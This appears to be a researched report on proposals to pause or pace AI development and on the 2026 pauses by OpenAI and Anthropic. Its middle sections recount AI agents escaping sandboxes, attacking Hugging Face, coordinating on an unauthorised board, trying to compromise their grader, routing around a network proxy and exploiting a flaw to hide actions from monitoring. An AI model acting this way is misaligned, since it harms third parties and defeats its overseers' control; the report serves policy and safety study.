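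A reader offered the American navy as a counterexample. After years of treaty limits, its total tonnage grew from about 2 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. The new fleet was also much more powerful for its size, because aircraft had kept improving while the navies built few large ships. The researcher who had done the search then looked at tonnage records for many countries, which seemed to show overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers.

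He decided not to trust the figures. They lumped warships together with supply vessels and active ships with reserves, and in places they seemed wrong by a factor of ten. Even accurate figures would have a problem, because the size of a navy depends mostly on whether its government expects a war. A naval specialist argued that without the war, the United States would not have had more than thirty large carriers in 1945, even if there had never been a treaty. The timing supports this argument, since the treaty limits had expired four years before the growth began.

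The search is useful evidence against treating overhang as certain, but it can't show that the risk is small. Hardly any important technology has been stopped from outside while its main input was growing several-fold a year, as AI compute has been. With so few relevant cases, finding no clear example is roughly what we would expect whether or not overhang was likely.

### The technologies that nobody built

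A list of famous treaties leaves out most of the technologies that people chose not to pursue. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives dozens of examples of delay or restraint. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb never got past the planning stage. Maas later said he had collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed further study.

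He argues that we probably underestimate how common restraint is. Weapons that states reject may be recorded only in footnotes or secret files, and people tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

The opposite mistake is possible too, because some technologies on the list may have failed for ordinary reasons. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation. He acknowledges that in some cases people stopped because they thought a project impractical or too expensive. We also cannot work out how often restraint succeeds from cases of restraint alone, without a matching count of the dangerous technologies that people did build.

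He writes that English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had banned them. If that account is right, people can obey a nonexistent rule until someone tests it. AI developers' rivals and lawyers would test such a rule fairly soon.

### How AI differs from these cases

Most of the successful limits applied to a small number of makers. Five governments owned the major navies in 1922, and a few dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs. Frontier AI also has few makers now because large training runs are expensive. But the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress imply that the cost of reaching any given level of capability will fall quickly, so more developers will be able to reach it.

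It also helped when others could detect a violation from far away. A nuclear explosion in the air leaves radioactive traces, and a banned gas shows up in air samples. Large data centres are visible, but they resemble the Soviet vaccine plants more than battleships, because satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

The most serious difference from AI is probably commercial value. Battleships and test explosions cost governments money and earned them nothing, so a limit on both sides saved money. CFCs were profitable, but companies could sell substitutes. Recombinant DNA was mostly a research tool during the pause, and the known breach at San Francisco came once researchers were racing to clone insulin. Verfassungsblog lists several things that helped past restraint, including long development without profitable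 products along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion, and finds them weaker or absent in AI. AI companies can sell each model while they develop the next, so a pause costs them revenue from the first day.

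## Which one-off interventions have been proposed for advanced AI?

Proposals for one-off interventions in AI development differ mainly in when the intervention would happen and what would remain in place afterwards. Some would begin only after a warning sign or a disaster, while others would begin now and use the delay to set up more durable measures. Almost all would combine the intervention with other measures.

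### A one-month convention

William MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, would set a definite point for responding to a gradual speed-up in AI progress. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once progress crossed a threshold. A panel of experts would decide when progress had crossed it, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators. During that month, the US would host a convention to draft treaties on subjects that have little or no law today, including limits on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal AI models.

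MacAskill wants the threshold to come before AI can cause a catastrophe and before any country is far ahead of the rest. While rivals can still withhold equipment, steal a model or even threaten nuclear retaliation, the leading country has reasons to bargain. But if the threshold comes too early, politicians will not believe that an intelligence explosion is near, and AI systems will be less able to help delegates work out what the treaties should contain.

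MacAskill argues that even a country in the lead has reasons to pause, because pausing would make rivals less likely to steal models, cut off supplies or attack first, and because political leaders may fear an upheaval that could remove them from power. The country would also lose little by pausing if its lead were much longer than a month. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months.

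Getting the timing right would be harder. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic, more than twice the length of the planned pause, to establish that the company's progress had sped up, and public benchmarks had barely shown it. A panel without that kind of access could easily declare the threshold too late. MacAskill concedes that the plan would not help if AI went from the threshold to dangerous abilities within days or weeks, though he thinks that very unlikely. A reader of the proposal raised the opposite worry, that the panel might declare an explosion because models had passed some benchmark, even though no explosion was under way.

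A month is also very little time to write treaties. MacAskill expects the promise of a convention to lead think tanks and governments to draft them beforehand, much as people often write most of a constitution before the convention that adopts it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty partly supports him. Negotiators in Moscow settled its text in under two weeks in July 1963, but this followed nearly five years of failed talks.

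If delegates agreed, the treaties would outlast the pause and could also extend it. If delegates failed to agree, developers would resume with the same incentives as before, and countries that had not paused would have gained a month.

### Treaties kept ready for a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think that governments may not act until there is a crisis, such as a financial collapse, the misuse of autonomous weapons, or a loss of control over an AI system. States would then adopt "off-the-shelf" treaties, prepared in advance in separate modules, with red lines for unacceptable risks written in. The paper also recommends giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in crises and building tools to shut models down. These institutions would remain after the emergency, and the treaties would determine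 how long any restrictions lasted.

The argument rests on how governments responded to past crises. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 led to new international safety rules, and states adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and tougher rules for banks. Wilkinson and colleagues find that governments respond best to crises when they can use existing institutions and monitoring systems.

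Waiting for a crisis is dangerous if the first serious one is irreversible. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that they do not want a crisis, but that one will probably produce rules of some kind, and rushed rules are likely to be bad. This is a good reason to prepare draft agreements, but a weaker reason to expect anyone to sign them, as the long wait for the Kigali Amendment showed. They also observe that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models, and that the US sees no need for an international agreement when it can regulate at home.

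A crisis would therefore have to be bad enough to change minds in Washington and Beijing but mild enough for both governments to keep functioning. Events in 2026 suggest that the first condition is hard to meet. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September, the heads of the main AI companies called for slower progress. But neither government had agreed to slow AI through regulation when Nautilus published the interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* later that autumn.

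### Slowing the American frontier

The AI Futures Project is confident that the US government should start pacing aggressively at about the point it calls Automated Coder, even without a crisis. At that point, companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. The project's staff have median forecasts for reaching it that range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be worthwhile, but all favour starting moderate pacing now so that officials learn how to do it.

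The government would begin with a temporary halt. It would then either require companies to reserve minimum shares of their compute for customers and safety research, or bar them from using their newest models for AI research. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check compliance. They would not have to judge what counts as safety research, which is often unclear, because companies would have to publish whatever they did with the safety share. A company that used this share to improve capabilities would pay the full cost but share the benefit with competitors.

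The final stage would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might allow each an average risk of about 1% a month. In the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, this kind of regime lowers the total risk from 75% to 40%. A calculation from the proposal's figures, treating each month's risk as independent, shows that three companies at 1% a month would reach a total risk of 40% after about 17 months and about 66% after three years. A monthly limit therefore does not cap the total, and it would have to become stricter as the period lengthened.

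Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turn the compute limits into a more specific plan. Each company would log and classify every job its chips ran and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In their illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64% to 19% of its compute and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that capping capability work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

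Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to set up a longer-lasting regime. One candidate is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an agreement between the US and China. As Gan summarises it, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips throughout the pause, and training takes place only in audited data centres.

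Critics of pacing in one country usually say that China would take the lead. The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies rely heavily on copying American models and methods, so they would slow down too. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely, and the US could speed up again if the gap began to close. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar conclusion, estimating that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely.

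These estimates suggest that the United States could tolerate a short slowdown but not a long one. They assume that China would not respond by increasing its own research effort. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, partly because governments may regulate badly or give a few companies too much power. For now they would rather prepare by improving reporting and verification.

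### Amodei's steps and OpenAI's limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the time to act had already come. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and cited the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to twelve months misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

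Amodei, who does not want to halt training, proposes three steps. First, companies would admit embedded outside evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. The third step is an attempt to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels for an agreement with those states, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles.

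Amodei hopes to gain a year or two before models reach critical abilities. He would put the time into aligning models with human values and understanding how they work. The evaluators and shared standards would presumably stay in place afterwards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds principles for legislation, which would make the plan depend less on the companies' goodwill.

The speed limit is probably the least workable part. The New Indian Express argues that satellites could count missile launchers, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. Amodei acknowledges that companies could game limits on inputs. Evaluators inside the companies would see much more than a satellite could, but China would have to let them into its companies too.

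Under the plan, the US would also slow down while widening its lead through chip controls and stricter protection of AI models. The same article cites a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. By that reasoning, Amodei should give more attention to sharing evidence of danger with Beijing, which his essay covers in one sentence.

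*Who Can Say No?* points out that Amodei himself calls the higher levels of global agreement unlikely, and the early reactions support him. President Trump refused to slow down, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a post on the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he disputes the premise that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If he is right, an extra year or two would not be enough even if every company kept to the plan.

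On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed humans. Such a limit caps AI's level of ability, whereas a speed limit allows AI to reach any level eventually. It would be a standing rule that takes effect when AI reaches the cap, and it would offer protection only while the cap remained in place.

Any such cap needs a way to measure abilities above the human level, and current tests do this poorly. People can solve every puzzle in ARC-AGI-3, so a model slightly better than people and one vastly better could both score 100%. Developers may also discover how capable a model is only after training it. Harder tests and checks during training would help, but somebody would still have to decide which abilities count, because a model can be far better than people at mathematics and worse than them at other tasks.

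### Stopping the supply of training chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Under this pause, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which would run approved models efficiently but be impractical for training new ones. In some designs, the manufacturer builds the model's architecture and weights into the circuits, so nobody can replace the model with a better one.

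Three of the people who wrote the report say in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, that it concludes a pause of this kind could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that the full ten years would require both the US and China to take part. The trigger is therefore an agreement between two governments that each want to pause if they can verify that the other has.

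A few states could enforce the production ban because so few companies make the essential equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on one German supplier for its mirrors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. It concludes that governments could, in the worst case, halt all production of new chips.

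Millions of chips are already in use, and Barnett considers chips that have been sold much harder to track than new ones. Fithian answers that companies leave long paper trails for expensive equipment, not least because they claim it against tax. Inspectors would register the existing chips and, until inference-only chips replaced them, check that nobody was using them for training.

The tools for that check are still in development. Inspectors might rerun a sample of a data centre's work to see whether the answers match, or use mathematical proofs to confirm that a computation followed the rules without revealing its contents. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, supports this work but warns against putting most technical and political effort into it. Verifying that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder, but it would let some training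 continue.

Fithian thinks inspectors could tolerate imperfect tools because any cheating would have to be on an enormous scale. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. But whether cheating would still require that scale in ten years depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only two after a decade. It would still need at least 1,000 if efficiency improved by no more than about 1.6-fold a year.

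A pause might well slow efficiency gains that much, since researchers would have few chips on which to test new methods. If the only further gain were as large as the 2.6-fold one that Tadepalli found to be independent of scale, the run would still need nearly 40,000 chips, which would be very hard to hide. The ten-year estimate is therefore plausible if most progress really does depend on large training runs, and much too optimistic if it does not. (These calculations use Fithian's figure for Astra and are not the report's own. A model well beyond Astra would need more chips to begin with.)

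Under the hardwired pause, factories would stop making training chips, and the stock would shrink as old chips left service. Developers therefore could not restart with a sudden leap in compute, as they could after a ban on training alone, which lets useful chips pile up. If the agreement collapsed, however, the factories could presumably return to making training chips.

The three professors acknowledge other difficulties in Mint. Today's leading developers could become monopolists because nobody could train a better model, so governments would have to regulate their market power. The plan would also prevent some useful research, though it allows for internationally governed sites where researchers could still use training chips openly. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part, but that it could change quickly if AI cripples important infrastructure.

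### How long would a violator need?

The limits in a pause could also be based on breakout time, the time a violator would need to get from what the agreement permits to something dangerous. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, limited centrifuges and uranium so that the country would always be at least a year from having enough material for a bomb.

For AI, the trigger would be an estimate that breakout time had fallen below a target, perhaps two or three years. Inspectors would then require countries to give up some of their chips, or companies to delete their strongest models so that a violator had to start from a weaker one. Deletion could not set a violator back further than the best model released for download, because anyone can keep a copy of it. If four times the compute makes research twice as fast, as Gan assumes in an earlier model, giving up three quarters of its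 chips would lengthen a violator's breakout time from a year and a half to three years.

Nobody can measure how close an AI project is to a dangerous ability the way inspectors can weigh uranium, and each gain may make the next one faster. A wide margin partly makes up for this. If governments aim for a three-year margin and have overestimated it threefold, they still have one year to respond.

The margin also shrinks as compute grows, so governments would have to keep restoring it. In Gan's calibration, halving the cost of monitoring allows two countries to sustain a pause through month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. These figures suggest that a pause as long as Plan A's 60 months would need either very cheap monitoring or limits on the growth of chips, though they are not a forecast for Plan A.

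If an agreement of this kind ended, its protection would soon disappear. After the US left the Iran agreement in 2018, Iran expanded uranium enrichment, and its estimated breakout time eventually fell to weeks.

### One actor deciding for everyone

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that the first people to build a sufficiently powerful AI would need to use it for a "pivotal act", a decisive step that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example was using the AI to burn all the world's GPUs. He offered this as a stand-in for the real act and a rough guide to how much power it would take. He did not believe anything much weaker would work, and he thought nobody yet knew how to build an AI that could perform such an act safely.

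A technical success would trigger this intervention, and one developer would both carry it out and enforce it. Its effect is supposed to be permanent. It comes closest of these proposals to a pure one-off intervention because it needs no later cooperation from anyone.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected the same year that even planning a pivotal act does harm. He argued that a company that intends to impose its will on the world by force gives rivals and governments good reason to fear it and race against it. Its own staff may also find it harder to trust one another. Critch thought advocates of acting alone had overlooked an alternative, in which a developer shows governments what its AI can do and the governments use their own authority to control the hardware. He later wrote about pivotal "processes", in which many people and institutions would bring about the same result.

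Defenders of the pivotal act reply that governments may respond too slowly or incompetently, and the muted official response to the Hugging Face attack partly supports this. But the reply does not answer Critch's point that rivals would react to the plan long before anyone could carry it out. The developer also could not correct the act if it had misjudged its own AI. And destroying chips would not destroy the knowledge of how to make them, so the developer would have to keep watch afterwards or repeat the act.

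### An agreement with no end date

MIRI's draft international agreement of November 2025 takes almost the opposite approach. A coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute. It would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and cap further training of existing models at 10^23. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost well under a million dollars. People could keep using today's AI applications.

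A signature would start this regime, but the later inspections would provide the protection. The regime would last until AI development could proceed without risking catastrophe, and the draft sets no date for that. Because better algorithms would make fixed limits less effective, the draft also restricts dangerous research and lets a technical body revise the thresholds.

That makes it better suited to a steadily growing technology than a fixed cap or a month-long pause. It also demands more of the people living under it, because governments would have to monitor fairly small clusters and decide which research to allow, perhaps for decades. The draft's justification is that the parties do not trust one another, so only close verification would let either of them stop. If the inspections ended, most of the protection would end too. This is true to some degree of nearly every proposal in the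 table except the pivotal act, whose supporters want an effect nobody can undo.

| Proposal | Trigger | Act | Length | Who enforces it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's convention | Experts declare a threshold crossed | US pause and treaty drafting | One month, extendable | US government | Treaties, if delegates agree |
| Chatham House's ready-made treaties | An AI crisis | States adopt prepared texts | Set by each treaty | Governments and AI safety institutes | Treaties and crisis institutions |
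| AI Futures Project's pacing | Full automation of coding, or earlier | Limits on compute, research use of AI, or risk | About a year if the US acts alone | US government and auditors | Audits and published safety research |
| Amodei's steps | Already met, in his view | Outside evaluators, then agreed limits | A year or two gained | Companies, then governments | Evaluators and shared standards |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | AI reaches the permitted margin over humans | Cap on ability | As long as the cap holds | Whoever can test unreleased models | Nothing, unless the cap stays |
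| Hardwired pause | US–China agreement | End production of training-capable chips | A decade or more | States that control the chip supply | Few training chips, but working factories |
| Breakout-time pause | A violator's path becomes too short | Remove chips or delete models | As long as inspectors keep adjusting it | Parties to the agreement | A margin that soon shrinks |
| Pivotal act | One developer builds a powerful enough AI | Stop all other developers | Permanent, if it works | That developer | One actor with decisive power |
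| MIRI's draft agreement | Governments sign | Compute limits, chip tracking and research bans | No end date | Coalition led by the US and China | Little, if inspections stop |

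## What have the pauses tried in AI so far achieved?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed parts of their own work at least six times. They used the time to fix real security flaws, but the pauses probably delayed AI progress by a few weeks at most.

### The six-month pause that nobody took

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk,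 who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that July.

The following six months nonetheless looked a little like a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and no company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 before the autumn. But the labs were preparing the models that overtook GPT-4 the next year, so someone who watched only product releases might have wrongly thought they had complied.

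### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. About 1,200 of them escaped their sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them. Around 95% of the agents ran an internal research model.

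OpenAI did not know about the intrusion at first, but acted quickly once it did. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 20 July, OpenAI had also described a milder warning sign, a model that kept looking for ways out of its sandbox where earlier models would have given up. The company had paused internal access to that model and built new evaluations.

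OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the attack, the company immediately barred its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restored this work piece by piece. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. In August it held back more work because of separate evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

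OpenAI paused its largest planned RL run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). Neither post gives the date the pause began, but if it was 21 July, the pause lasted 38 days.

Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. It also reported that the number of experiments per researcher reached OpenAI's highest recorded level in mid-August, while the largest run was still on hold. That count doesn't measure the experiments' size or value, and OpenAI maintained that the new security standards had caused great cost and delay. Both could be true if researchers ran more small experiments while they waited for the large ones. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, which was six days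 after the largest run restarted. That run was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it may not have delayed the release.

The company did change how it worked. It isolated risky jobs more strictly from the internet and from one another. It also extended monitoring to all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors now check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

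This monitoring may matter more than the pause, which lasted two weeks, about 4% of a year, and is now over. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers for as long as OpenAI keeps the rule.

OpenAI's tests of Astra were encouraging. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. But OpenAI ran these tests itself. It also credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running lines of research, so the pause may have had little to do with it.

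### The wider stop in September

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another agent got around its network restrictions. It was looking for obscure information in a training exercise without internet access, and when its searches failed, it began to probe the network. A proxy blocked its first attempt to reach a public chatbot, but it found another route, asked a simple question about France, and then sent 18 requests for help with its task. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic shutdown failed and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. That was much longer than the 30-minute standard OpenAI had described a month earlier.

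The escape is mixed evidence that the summer's repairs worked. In September OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert, whereas in July an outside company had noticed the attack first. But the network controls failed again.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It made resuming conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further for weaknesses. It also decided not to train the affected model any further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) connects the pause with agents that had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI had disclosed those incidents hours earlier, but it attributed the pause to the escape of 20 September.

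The pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI put its length at 11 days, which means the company counted from the day of the escape. The decision to stop everything else came later and became public around 25 September, so most of the work probably stopped for six to eleven days. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks people outside the company could easily have believed that the pause was still in force.

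The September pause provides the best evidence of repairs. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research systems, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by much web software. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February without releasing a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). After OpenAI reported the danger, the developers released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. Outsiders can check that repair, and it protects many organisations besides OpenAI.

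On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Shelving a release keeps a model from customers and costs the company sales, but it does not by itself stop the company from using the model in research or building a successor.

### Anthropic's suspensions and its six-week delay

Anthropic also had accidents. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks). This appears to have been a narrower pause than OpenAI's, because the rest of training continued.

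The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was different because no incident had prompted it. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* explains that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. Anthropic therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The main aims were to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

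Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei acknowledges in a note to the essay that this will recover some of the lost time, though by no means all. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) also lists what Anthropic has done during the delay. The company has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security and is moving more than 100 other employees. It now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The vulnerability count is Anthropic's own and does not show how serious the flaws were.

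Moving the staff off capability research could have a longer effect than postponing a training run, because it slows progress for as long as they stay in their new jobs, while a postponement shifts the schedule only once.

Anthropic also announced that after training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

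Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post in the Tech Trenches newsletter, points out that the company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Investors do not seem to have considered the delay expensive. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

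### How much progress did the stops forgo?

If METR's time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 1.27 in six weeks (2^0.345, because six weeks is about 0.345 of four months). A complete six-week stop would forgo that growth, so a model that would have managed 20-hour tasks on a given date would instead manage tasks of just under 16 hours. If time horizons double every 89 days, which is METR's faster estimate, the factor would be 1.39.

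The true factor for Anthropic is probably lower. If smaller experiments recover half of the lost time, it falls to 1.13. New chips could also make up some of the lost time, since a run that starts six weeks late can be about 20% larger if the compute available for training grows fivefold a year.

The last column of the table applies the four-month doubling to each stop except the 2023 letter, for which it uses the seven-month doubling that METR found over the longer period. The figures are upper limits because the calculation assumes that all of the company's progress ceased.

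| Stop | Cause | What stopped | What continued | Length | Most it could have forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Fear of models beyond GPT-4 | Nothing | Everything | Six months requested | Nothing (1.81 if all labs had complied) |
| OpenAI's RL pause | Hugging Face attack | RL on models meant for release | Smaller runs, other research, products | Two weeks | 1.08 |
| OpenAI's largest RL run | Hugging Face attack, Astra's hacking ability | One planned run | Smaller runs, other research, products | Perhaps 38 days | 1.24 |
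| OpenAI's September pause | Agent reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of top models | Work on less capable models | Up to 11 days | 1.06 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Planned release | Other development, from 1 October | No end date announced | Unclear |
| Anthropic's suspensions | Apparently its own hacking incidents | Outside cyber tests, riskier training environments | Other training | Several weeks | Unclear |
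| Anthropic's delay | Higher safety standard | Pretraining of next model | Smaller research, existing products | At least six weeks | 1.27 |

Even the largest of these delays is modest by the field's standards, but the pauses were useful despite being short. OpenAI found and fixed several routes out of its systems in under two weeks, and might not have found proportionately more in a longer pause. Security repairs suit a short pause because engineers can look for a specific fault. Working out whether a model has the right aims is less well defined, and neither company has shown that a few weeks make much difference to it.

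### Did rivals slow down too?

One company's pause delays the frontier only if that company is in front or its rivals also wait. There is little sign that rivals waited. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said on 14 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, that its own most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Anthropic's suspensions that summer concerned its own systems. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver must slow down, but noted that the labs had no formal agreement to do so.

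Google seems not to have paused in the autumn. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's delay within hours with its proposal to limit how far AI may exceed humans, but did not match the delay.

American competition law makes it harder for companies to pause together. Holland & Knight warn that courts could treat an agreement between rivals to slow development as a restriction of output. If courts decided that restricting output was its only purpose, the agreement would be automatically illegal, and a safety motive would probably not change that. A company that pauses alone avoids this risk, so without government help the law favours solo pauses, which slow frontier development the least.

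### Who decided when it was safe to resume?

OpenAI decided for itself when to restart, and Anthropic will do the same in January. OpenAI's conditions for ending the September pause were at least fairly specific, since an outside tester could check whether the same route to the internet still worked. Anthropic, which had already withdrawn a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, has not published a comparable test for ending its delay.

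Outside checks were limited. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

It is even harder to check whether Anthropic's delay is real. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. Others reply that the company would lose trust and gain little by faking a pause, and that an employee would probably expose it.

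The best evidence that something changed is Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing. On 26 October, five weeks before the essay, the company told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed some work. The prospectus cannot show how much work Anthropic would otherwise have done in those weeks.

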